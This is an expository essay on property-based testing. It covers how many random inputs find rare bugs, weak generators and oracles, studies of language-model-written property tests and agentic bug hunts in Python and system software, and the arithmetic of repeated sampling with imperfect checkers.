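Hypothesis tests each property on 100 inputs by default. That is enough to find common bugs, but it would find a bug that affects one input in 10,000 only about 1% of the time. A 95% chance of finding that bug takes about 30,000 inputs. In de Oliveira and colleagues' sample, programmers who set the number themselves most often chose 10.

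The same formula gives an upper bound on *q* when every test passes. If (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, then *n* passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3, and for small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* passes and no failures, *q* is therefore at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred passes limit the failure rate to about 3%, and 30,000 limit it to about 0.01%. The tests can still miss rarer bugs, whereas the error bound of Freivalds's test holds for every wrong product.

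The rule holds only for independent draws, and it bounds the failure rate only for the distribution the input generator draws from. If a test of the addition function that goes wrong above 10,000 draws both arguments uniformly from −20,000 to 20,000, about 44% of pairs fail. If it draws them from −20 to 20, the range in Claessen and Hughes's first example of an integer generator, no pair ever fails. A million passes on that range would show only that the function is reliable on small numbers.

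Hypothesis's draws aren't fully independent either. It deliberately repeats values within an input, and Keefer notes that it also searches source code for constants to try, which could lead it to 10,000. Hypothesis also tracks which inputs it has tried and may stop early if none are left. For example, a test whose only input is a whole number from 0 to 19 runs 20 times, once per value, instead of 100. The table therefore shows how sample size matters but doesn't predict how a particular Hypothesis test will perform.

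Most of the faults that property-based tests find turn up quickly. Ravi and Coblenz (2025) measured this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* using mutation testing, which involves inserting small faults, called mutants, into a program and counting how many the tests detect. Of the mutants that property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. That figure excludes mutants that no input revealed, so it doesn't measure how many rare bugs remain. The Hypothesis developers describe tens of thousands of inputs as reasonable for a one-off test, and have seen new bugs appear after several million inputs while testing SymPy, a Python algebra library.

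### Input generators that miss rare cases

A better input generator often helps more than a longer run. The approximate bin-packing solver fails on the six sizes given earlier, on 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, on 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, and on others. If the test draws six sizes uniformly from 1 to 10, these three combinations account for 315 of the million possible lists, and 100 draws include at least one of them only about 3% of the time. If it draws sizes from 2 to 5 instead, they account for 315 of 4,096 lists, and 100 draws almost always include one. The narrower range would miss bugs that involve large items, so a good input generator would use both ranges.

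In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of input generator matters. They inserted 167 bugs into several Haskell programs, including search trees and small programming languages, and counted a bug as found only if the test revealed it within a minute in all ten trials. A generator written by hand to produce valid inputs found every bug, while one derived automatically from the data types in QuickCheck missed 43.

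Keles and colleagues found cases where larger inputs made bugs harder to find, even though each one exercises more of the program. In one case, the faulty program could delete a key from a search tree only if the key was at the root. The test deleted two keys in both orders and compared the results. It exposed the bug only when one key was at the root and the other moved there after the first deletion, which becomes less likely as the tree grows.

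### Preconditions that discard most inputs

The easiest way to get valid inputs is to generate random ones and discard those that fail the precondition. This can discard most of the inputs and leave an unrepresentative sample. To test a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, Claessen and Hughes generated random lists and kept the ordered ones. In one run, QuickCheck reached its limit of 1,000 generated inputs with only 64 valid tests.

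Another run reached 100 valid tests, but 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had one element. Most were this short because a list with no elements or one is always in order, while five different numbers in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being sorted, and ten have a chance of about 1 in 3.6 million. Only the other 19 tests could have exposed a program that worked only on lists of up to one element. The programmer can avoid this problem by generating ordered lists directly, for instance by sorting random ones with a trusted function.

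The problem is harder to notice when the precondition depends on a program's behaviour. Claessen and Hughes also tested a unification program, which tries to make two expressions identical by filling in their variables. Many of its properties applied only when unification succeeded. Every property passed, but in over 95% of the valid tests one of the expressions was just a variable, which made the task trivial. They then generated each pair by replacing different parts of one expression with variables, which cut trivial cases to 20–25%.

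Hypothesis doesn't count discarded inputs towards its 100 test inputs, and its statistics show how many it has discarded. It gives up on a test only if, with 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of inputs would meet the precondition. These rules prevent a test from passing with hardly any valid inputs, but it can still pass with 100 trivial ones, so a programmer still has to look at what the input generator produces.

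### Oracles that are too weak

No number of inputs will reveal a fault that the oracle can't detect. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes a fault in an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft told to circle a point flew a neat racetrack pattern 8.5 nautical miles away and never crossed the point. The simulator's property-based tests for this manoeuvre all passed because they checked the order of the turns and straight sections but not the aircraft's position.

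An oracle can also miss a bug because it takes its expected value from the program under test. Canedo lowered a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots, which made the racetrack 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning formula and the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the tests caught eight more of the 46 mutants for that part of the simulator.

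A stricter oracle is better only if the property is true. Otherwise the test rejects correct programs, as the comparison of whole packings does. Claessen and Hughes found that the errors they uncovered were split roughly equally among the program, the property and the input generator. A failing test is therefore a reason to investigate but not yet proof of a bug in the program. If the input is valid and the property is required, though, a single counterexample proves the program wrong, however many inputs were tested.

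### Compared with other methods

An ordinary unit test checks a program on inputs that the test's author chose. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of a test checking that the absolute value of 0 is 0. Suppose a mutant, a version of the program with a deliberate fault, reverses the sign of every number except 0, instead of only negative numbers. It passes the test, but any positive input exposes the fault.

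Ravi and Coblenz compared property-based tests with unit tests in 40 Python projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test. Unit tests still found more in total, because there were many more of them. According to Canedo's account of the study, the two kinds of test together detected 1,610 mutants. Unit tests found 1,365 of these, and property-based tests found 467, including 245 that the unit tests missed.

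Canedo's own results favour unit tests more strongly. Of 366 mutants in the simulator, the hand-written unit tests found 64 that the property-based tests missed, while the property-based tests found only three that the unit tests missed. Canedo wrote both sets of tests for a single system, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other software. Still, neither study supports replacing unit tests with property-based ones. A unit test is also a simple way to ensure that a particular awkward input is always tested.

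Fuzzing also runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, but usually looks only for crashes and similar failures. Many fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches and alter the most promising ones, which helps when valid inputs are rare. Keles and colleagues tried this on a security model for which purely random generation almost never produced a valid input. Their fuzzers did much worse than a hand-written input generator, finding roughly 30 of the inserted bugs at least once in ten runs but fewer than ten of them in every run.

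A fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss a sorting function that loses numbers without crashing. Naziri and colleagues compared two compiler fuzzers with property-based tests written by a language model. One fuzzer found 23 crashes, the other found 4, and the property-based tests found 4, with none in common. Across all the programs in the study, most of the bugs the property-based tests found were wrong results rather than crashes. The researchers suggest combining the two methods by using fuzzers to generate inputs and properties to check the outputs.

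Testing gives less assurance than a proof but takes less work, and it can come first. In Lava, a system for designing circuits, proving a property of something like a 32-bit multiplier could take a long time, so Claessen and Hughes ran QuickCheck to catch obvious mistakes and then called the theorem prover.

The tests also caught errors outside the scope of the proofs. The researchers proved properties of their circuits only for particular input sizes, such as an adder for two numbers of fixed length, while QuickCheck varied the lengths at random. They often found that they had forgotten to define the circuit for one of the other combinations of lengths.

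## Property-based tests written by AI, and what they have found

Programmers use property-based tests less than unit tests, largely because they are harder to write. Someone has to think of a property worth checking and build a generator that produces suitable inputs. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, 2023) describes both tasks as pain points. Language models can now do much of this work, and people use the resulting tests in two ways.

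Property-based tests written by AI have two uses. One is to look for bugs in existing software, which usually has documentation and maintainers who can settle whether a surprising result is a bug. The other is to check code that an AI system has just written. In that case, whether the user receives the code may depend on the test.

Mistakes in the tests matter more in an automatic loop than in bug hunting. A false alarm, meaning a test that fails although the software is correct, takes a bug hunter some time to read. In an automatic loop, it can lead the AI system to "repair" a correct program, and a bug that the tests miss goes straight to the user.

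### How much of the work models can do

Hypothesis has long included a "ghostwriter" that drafts tests by fixed rules, without a language model. Vikram had three language models write tests for 40 functions from Python libraries. The best, GPT-4, wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties stated in the documentation.

Later models do far better. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had models look for them by reading the documentation and writing tests. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but ordinary random inputs rarely trigger it and the library's own tests miss it. A model gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers remove that bug.

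When told to use Hypothesis and cover the documented rules, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the study, found 81.2%. These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary bugs, because the researchers dropped any problem on which two reference models both found every bug. Newer models have also replaced all those tested.

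Opus 4.8 needed little help devising properties. When asked only to write a test that fails, it found 39.3% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after exposing one. Instructions to use Hypothesis and test the whole documentation raised this to 80.8%. Adding a list of useful kinds of property and a template raised it by only another 0.2 percentage points, but improved the result for DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, by about 11 points.

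Most of the remaining misses came from the inputs. In a sample of undetected bugs, tests missed 31% because they discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bugs, and another 31% because the input generator's range didn't include those inputs. For well-documented libraries, then, strong models have removed much of the work of thinking up properties, but choosing inputs is still a problem. The benchmark doesn't measure what happens when the documentation leaves the intended behaviour unclear.

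### An agent that searched 100 Python packages

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, looked for bugs that nobody had planted. They wrote a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which directs it through six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a module, a file or a single function.
2. Read its documentation and source code, and other code that uses it.
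3. Propose properties that this material supports.
4. Write Hypothesis tests for them.
5. Run the tests and examine each failure. If it looks like a false alarm, revise the test and run it again.
6. Report any failure that still looks like a bug, with a short script that reproduces it.

The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages. They chose 30 of the packages by hand, half of them from Python's standard library, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent took about nine minutes per module and produced 984 bug reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each.

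To estimate how many reports were valid, the researchers had Claude score them all, then reviewed a sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80% themselves. Of these, 56% described valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%), and 32% (19% to 45%) described valid bugs that the researchers also considered worth reporting to the maintainers.

Dividing $5.56 by 0.56 gives about $10 per valid bug, the figure the researchers report. The cost per bug worth sending is about $17. Both figures assume that the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports, which the sample left out, was as good as the rest. If that fifth contained no valid bugs, the cost per valid bug would be about $12.

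These figures exclude the time people spent reading the reports, which were hard to judge. Two researchers rated each report separately, and their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They resolved their differences by discussion, then used what they had learned to write a stricter scoring guide for Claude. Of the 21 reports that received full marks under this guide, 18 were valid and 17 were worth sending.

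One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Its *wald* function sometimes returned negative numbers, even though it draws random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, a transcript of the session, shows Claude finding the bug by inferring properties of the function from its documentation and tests, then using Hypothesis to search for counterexamples.

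The cause was subtracting two nearly equal numbers. A computer stores each with about 16 significant digits, so when their true difference is tiny, rounding can make the result negative. NumPy's maintainers accepted a patch.

Another bug was in a package of tools for Amazon's cloud services. A function meant to split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The agent caught this by testing the property that joining the chunks gives back the original dictionary.

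### False alarms from unclear intent

The agent's instructions allow it to test only properties that developers claim their code has, but it can misread those claims. The web library *requests* contains a class called *LookupDict*, which inherits from Python's standard dictionary. The agent inferred from the name and inheritance that the class should behave like a dictionary, and reported a bug when its test showed otherwise. Someone had raised the same point in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to work like a dictionary.

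Even careful human review doesn't remove all such cases. Maaz and colleagues picked five especially interesting bugs to report, and one concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested the seemingly safe property that Easter always falls on a Sunday. For the Julian calendar, the function sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ, but acknowledged that it was confusing.

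*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm caused by a line of documentation. A SymPy function compares two algebraic expressions, *a* and *b*, and its documentation says it returns "<" if *a* < *b*. The paper's system therefore tested that the function returns "<" for *x* and *x*<sup>2</sup>. But the function sorts expressions into broad classes by how fast they grow, and all positive powers of *x* belong to the same class, so it can correctly return "=".

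In all three cases, the test accurately checked a reasonable reading of the code or documentation, and running it on more inputs would only have produced more failures. Someone who knew the software could have dismissed each report in a minute.

### Databases, compilers and system software

Vikram's team and Maaz's team tested only Python libraries. Naziri's team tried both teams' tools on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, compilers, system software, and engines that run language models. Many of these programs take input written in a particular language, such as a database query or a C program. For databases, compilers and system software, Naziri's team wrote a short piece of code that runs the program and returns its output, which took about 30 minutes per domain with a model's help.

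Vikram's tool gives a model the documentation of one feature, asks it for properties, and then asks for tests of those properties. Maaz and colleagues' agent also reads the source code, runs its tests and revises those that seem wrong. When both used Claude Opus 5 on 30 features of each program, Vikram's tool wrote 6,853 tests and the agent wrote 2,352, at similar cost.

The researchers then examined 30 distinct test failures from each tool. Nine of the agent's failures (30%) were real bugs, compared with four (13%) for Vikram's tool. The confidence intervals, 17–48% and 5–30%, overlap, so the samples are too small to confirm that the agent is more accurate. If the rates are about right, a person would find somewhat under 200 real bugs by checking either the agent's 627 failures or the 1,298 from Vikram's tool.

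In a longer search, the agent tested 742 features, and the researchers filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 of them, of which 65 were new bugs, spread across all ten programs, and 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed independently. Maintainers rejected three reports and had not yet answered the other 68.

The duplicates are still evidence that the tests find real bugs. The researchers counted a duplicate only if its first public report came after the knowledge cutoff of the model that found it, and they blocked the agent's access to the web, so the model had to find these bugs itself.

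Three rejections may seem hard to square with a sample in which 70% of the agent's failures were false alarms. The difference is filtering. Before filing anything, the researchers had an AI agent discard false alarms, and then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves. Putting the two studies together shows how much each stage of filtering matters, though they used different models and software:

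| What the researchers counted | Number | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures from Vikram's tool (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 13% |
| Test failures from the agent (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 30% |
| Reports the agent chose to make (Maaz and colleagues) | 50 | 56% |
| Reports with full marks from a model (Maaz and colleagues) | 21 | 86% |
| Reports filed after human review and since answered (Naziri and colleagues) | 112 | 97% |

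One of the confirmed bugs was in cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, "\*/2" in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie's list of upcoming runs. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed a run at midnight on Monday, which the manual's rule excludes.

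### Where the properties came from

Naziri and colleagues traced where the properties came from in a sample of 500 of the agent's tests. They found 78% in documentation and 14% in source code, and most of the rest had no identifiable source. These shares are approximate because two AI models labelled the sources and agreed in only 75% of the cases they both labelled.

For the engines that run language models, only 56% of the properties came from documentation and 38% came from code. A property taken from code is riskier because it can copy a mistake in the code, as Canedo's racetrack test did.

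These tests complement specialised fuzzers mainly by checking documented properties. Only 24 of the agent's 180 reported bugs were crashes, hangs or similar failures, the kind that most of these fuzzers look for. Over 12 hours, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzers in the compilers and in the database PostgreSQL, but the tests covered only 30 features of each program, while the fuzzers were not restricted to those features. In the deep learning library PyTorch, where all the tools tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests reached more branches than either fuzzer.

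Some documented behaviour is hard to test because the program never reveals it. Cronie's manual explains which lines in a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't show how it has read a given line. The agent's test therefore wrote 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, and then added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting.

That trick depends on a limit unrelated to the property, and many programs have no such limit. Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, but they didn't try it.

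They also found that a finished test suite can miss a bug the agent has already detected. In one session, the agent reported that a PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who kept only the tests would have had no record of the bug.

### Judging code that AI wrote

Short programs written by AI can pass their unit tests and still violate the specification. Holloway, Wang and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (2026), had models write property-based tests for programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property-based test. On one of the two benchmarks, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a hidden set of tests failed a property-based test.

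Some of these failures may be due to faulty tests, but a manual audit found that 26% of them exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which were supposed to define what was correct. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) found larger gaps with two much older models, StarCoder and CodeLlama. Between 18% and 23% of their solutions failed the properties outright, and another 30% to 32% met them only in part.

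A failed test can also help the AI system fix its program. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loop for this called Property-Generated Solver, in which one model acts as both code writer and tester. The code writer proposes a program, while the tester reads the same task and writes up to five properties, along with code to check them and a script that generates 20 inputs. If the program fails, the tester sends back the input, the wrong output and a description of the violated property. The code writer then tries again, up to five times.

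When several inputs fail, the tester sends the shortest. One of the models solved 74.5% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, when it was sent the shortest failing input, and 71.5% when it was sent the longest. The result supports Keefer's advice to put a shrunk input in the next prompt.

The loop solved more problems than simple prompting did with all three models on all three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the strongest model's score rose from 64.4% to 74.5%. Much of that gain comes from having any kind of feedback, since the best competing method reached 72.5% without using properties. Across the whole study, the loop beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points.

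He, Shao and colleagues argue that the method works because properties are easier to write than programs. On the hardest LiveCodeBench tasks, one model solved 1.1% at the first attempt but wrote accurate checks for 48.9%. This comparison makes the checks look somewhat better than they are, because an accurate check may cover only part of the task, as the order-only check for sorting does.

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write both property-based tests and ordinary tests with fixed inputs and expected outputs for 16 programs with known faults. Each kind found the fault in 11 programs, and together they found it in 13.

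The misses depended on which inputs the model chose. One faulty program was too slow at computing large Fibonacci numbers. The property-based test exposed the problem by drawing positions up to 100 and timing out, but the fixed examples missed it because they stopped at 35. Another program was supposed to return one value for prime numbers and another for all other numbers, but it treated zero and negative numbers as prime. The fixed examples caught this because they included −1 and −7, while the property-based tests missed it because they drew only numbers from 1 upwards.

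The study covered only 16 programs, all reference solutions from a benchmark, so it can't show which kind of test is better at catching AI's mistakes. Its most useful result may come from the preparation, when the researchers removed faulty tests by hand. They discarded 48 of the 468 fixed examples (10%) but only 7 of the 146 property-based tests (5%). This fits He, Shao and colleagues' argument that a model is more likely to get a property right than an exact output. The difference would matter more in an automatic loop, where nobody removes the faulty tests.

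### When the code and the test share an error

If a model misunderstands a task, its program and its test may both contain the mistake. In an example from He, Shao and colleagues, the task is to list a number's prime factors, so the correct answer for 12 is 2, 2, 3. A model that overlooks repeated factors writes a program that returns 2, 3. It may then write a test that expects 2, 3, which the program passes.

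A good property can break this circle. If the factors must multiply to the original number, the test rejects 2, 3 as the factors of 12, because 2 × 3 is 6. But the tester has to come up with that property. If it makes the same mistake of counting each prime only once, it may write the property "no factor appears twice", which accepts the wrong answer 2, 3 and rejects the right one, 2, 2, 3. Testing a million numbers wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the loop would push a correct program towards the wrong answer.

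To guard against bad properties, Property-Generated Solver discards any that reject a known correct answer from the task's published examples. The published examples in the researchers' illustration of this task are 10, with factors 2 and 5, and 7, which is prime. Neither has a repeated factor, so the bad property would not be discarded.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Verification Trap* by adding a false sentence to the description of each programming task, such as one saying that a list is always sorted. They left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 candidate programs for each task, and the system chose one using tests that a model had written from the same description.

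With the largest open model and no false sentence, at least one of the 64 candidate programs was correct on 90.5% of the tasks in one benchmark, and the system chose a correct one on 85.8%. Adding the false sentence lowered these figures to 84.0% and 72.0%. The share of tasks where the system chose a wrong program despite having a correct one available therefore rose from just under 5% to 12%.

The tests reflected the same false belief. In the three models measured, the share of tests containing an input that contradicted the false sentence fell by 9.6 to 18.9 percentage points, with the biggest drop in the largest model. In one task, the chosen program assumed that once a list contained an even number, every later number was even too, and no test included a mix of odd and even numbers that would have exposed the error.

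These tests weren't specifically property-based, but an input generator that draws only sorted lists would have the same blind spot.

More tests of the same kind barely helped. With a smaller model, the system started out choosing a correct program on 77.0% of tasks. Extra tests raised this by 0.97 points, and extra candidates lowered it slightly. Giving the tests less weight in the choice added 4.05 points, and a separate audit of the programs that didn't rely on the false sentence added up to 5.40. The models were small and are now old. A stronger one might reject a false statement instead of relying on it, but it would still have no reason to reject one that was plausible.

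### Making the tests more independent

Taking properties from documentation protects against errors that exist only in the code. It worked well in the bug hunts because people had written the documentation separately, often years earlier. New AI-written code may have no documentation except the user's request, which the AI may have misread when it wrote the code. If the request is wrong, as in *Verification Trap*, tests that follow it will be wrong too.

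Using a different model to write the tests helps if the error is specific to one model. Holloway and colleagues rotated which model wrote the tests and found that the failure rates weren't caused by models favouring their own code. But rotation can't reveal a misreading that all the models share.

Changing the instructions may matter more than changing the model. In *PBT-Bench*, the best single combination of model and prompt reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs, while all sixteen combinations of the original eight models and two prompts together found 363. Giving the same model the other prompt accounted for 30 of the 46 extra bugs. He, Wang and colleagues likewise reduced bad choices by removing the false sentence from only the test writer's instructions, but in practice nobody knows which sentence is false.

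Mutation testing deals with a different weakness, which is that a correct test can be too easy to pass. In Li and colleagues' system, one AI agent writes a property-based test and another tries to write a wrong program that passes it. If a sorting test checks only that the output is in order, the second agent might write a program that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever the input. The first agent then uses each wrong program that passes to strengthen the test.

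One function in the study labels the first and last items of a list. The researchers planted a bug that labelled every item as last. A model's ordinary test checked the length of the result and the first item's label, and missed the bug. The system's test also counted the labels and caught it. The system's tests detected 77% to 78% of the planted bugs, depending on the model, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models without the system. In a separate search for bugs, the researchers filed 56 of the system's reports after checking them by hand, and maintainers confirmed 45.

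A high mutation score doesn't rule out a misunderstanding shared by the test and the program. If the original program wrongly drops repeated factors, a test with the same mistake can still detect every mutant. Testing against the wrong programs written by Li and colleagues' second agent has a similar limit, because that agent has to decide what counts as wrong.

For new code, the most direct remedy is to ask the person who wants it what it should do. Tanaka and colleagues describe TiCoder, a system in which a model proposes tests along with candidate programs, and the user picks the tests that match what they meant. The system uses these choices to narrow down the programs. In benchmark evaluations, this improved the rate of correct first answers by an average of 46%.

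Asking the user to check properties takes their time, and they may approve one that is true but too weak, so this works best together with mutation testing. But the user doesn't have to read or understand the program. Someone shown the property "no prime factor appears twice" can reject it with one counterexample, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

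## Repeated sampling when the checker makes mistakes

How far extra tries can make up for a weak generator depends mostly on how often the checker accepts a wrong candidate.

### Many tries with a perfect checker

With a perfect checker, the loop succeeds if at least one of its *N* candidates is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the loop succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, the same formula as for finding a bug with *N* random inputs. At *p* = 0.01, 300 candidates give a 95% chance of success. In principle, a cheap, weak model could match a strong one by generating enough candidates.

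In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised hopes that repeated sampling would work in practice. They drew up to 10,000 candidates per task and measured solution coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one try. Five tries with the DeepSeek model solved more tasks than one try with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

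The software tasks came with tests that could pick out working programs. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, had no such tests, so the researchers tried three other ways of choosing an answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%.

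One of the three was majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Iyengar (2026) analysed the same samples in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and found that majority voting stayed near 43% while solution coverage reached 98%. Voting stalls because extra samples don't change which answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, majority voting over a large sample will almost certainly return a wrong answer, even though the sample almost certainly contains the right one.

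The software tests also gave wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. They also ran the tests from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, on solutions that the dataset listed as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of these solutions failed.

### What false accepts do to the arithmetic

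Let *t* be the true-accept rate, the probability that the checker accepts a correct candidate, and let *f* be the false-accept rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On each try, the generator produces a correct candidate that the checker accepts with probability *tp*, and a wrong one that it accepts with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The checker therefore accepts a candidate with probability

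*s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and the share of accepted candidates that are correct, the precision, is

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the loop returns the first accepted candidate and gives up after *N* tries. It returns something with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so it returns a correct answer with probability

precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a system that draws all *N* candidates first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random.

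Suppose a checker accepts every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones, so *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.05. At *p* = 0.1, *s* is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145 and the precision is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. Ten tries produce an accepted candidate 79% of the time, so the loop returns a correct answer about 55% of the time. At *p* = 0.01, the precision falls to 17%.

| *p* | Tries | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Correct with a perfect checker |
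|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55% | 25% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 69% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 17% | 83% | 63% |

For the first few tries, the loop does almost as well as it would with a perfect checker. After that, extra tries mostly replace "no answer" with an answer, which is usually wrong on the harder task. The precision doesn't depend on *N*, so the success rate on a task can't exceed the precision, however many tries the loop makes.

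A checker's effect is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*. Acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*, which is 20 in this example. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, a probability of 17%.

Harder tasks therefore need stricter checkers. With *t* = 1, a precision of 90% requires a false-accept rate of at most 1.2% at *p* = 0.1 and at most 0.11% at *p* = 0.01. Freivalds's check of matrix products can meet any such target with enough rounds, but rerunning a fixed test suite usually repeats its mistakes.

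A stricter checker may also reject more correct candidates, which matters most when tries are few. Suppose a stricter version of the same checker accepts half of the correct candidates and 0.5% of the wrong ones. At *p* = 0.1, its precision is 92% instead of 69%. Sampling with the stricter version succeeds 39% of the time after ten tries, compared with 55% for the lenient version. After fifty tries, it succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 69%.

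Iyengar found the same pattern with a coding agent and a language model that scored its software repairs. When the agent had one try per task, accepting only repairs with a score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs. It worked best to use no checker for one try, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

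These formulas treat *f* as fixed, but it can rise over time if a system searches for candidates that get past the checker or trains on the checker's verdicts.

### Unit tests that let bugs through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false accepts on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The paper used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false accept.

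One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so it would return 2 for 2.5. The program passed the original tests because their lists contained only integers. Another task is to sort a list of number words. Code Llama 7B wrote a program that dropped repeated words, much like the faulty sorting function in the section on property-based testing.

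Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits what a weak model can achieve by retrying. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy with any number of tries. Several models in the study were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

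The researchers also examined how many tries are worthwhile if returning a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false accept a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and ignored the computation used. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, so the user would do better not to use the model.

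A later try is riskier than the first, even though the generator doesn't change, because tasks differ in difficulty and a rejection suggests that the task is a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy (*p* = 0.87) and 42% are hard (*p* = 0.13). Its tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

With these figures, the first try returns a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A second try then has a 26% chance of returning a correct program and a 19% chance of returning a wrong one. After two rejections, a third try has a 15% chance of returning a correct program and a 21% chance of returning a wrong one, so the loop should stop after two tries if returning a wrong program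 does as much harm as returning a correct one does good.

More generally, if a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only when the precision is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 80% for *c* = 4 and 91% for *c* = 10.

The models in the study are now very old, and the best number of tries varied between them. When costs were small, it was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The limit on precision follows from the arithmetic, so it also applies to newer models, though a stronger model starts with a higher *p*.

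### The false-accept rate depends on the generator

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval+ comparison with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite result, in that the false-accept rate rose with model strength. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, the lowest rate, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, the highest.

Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct.

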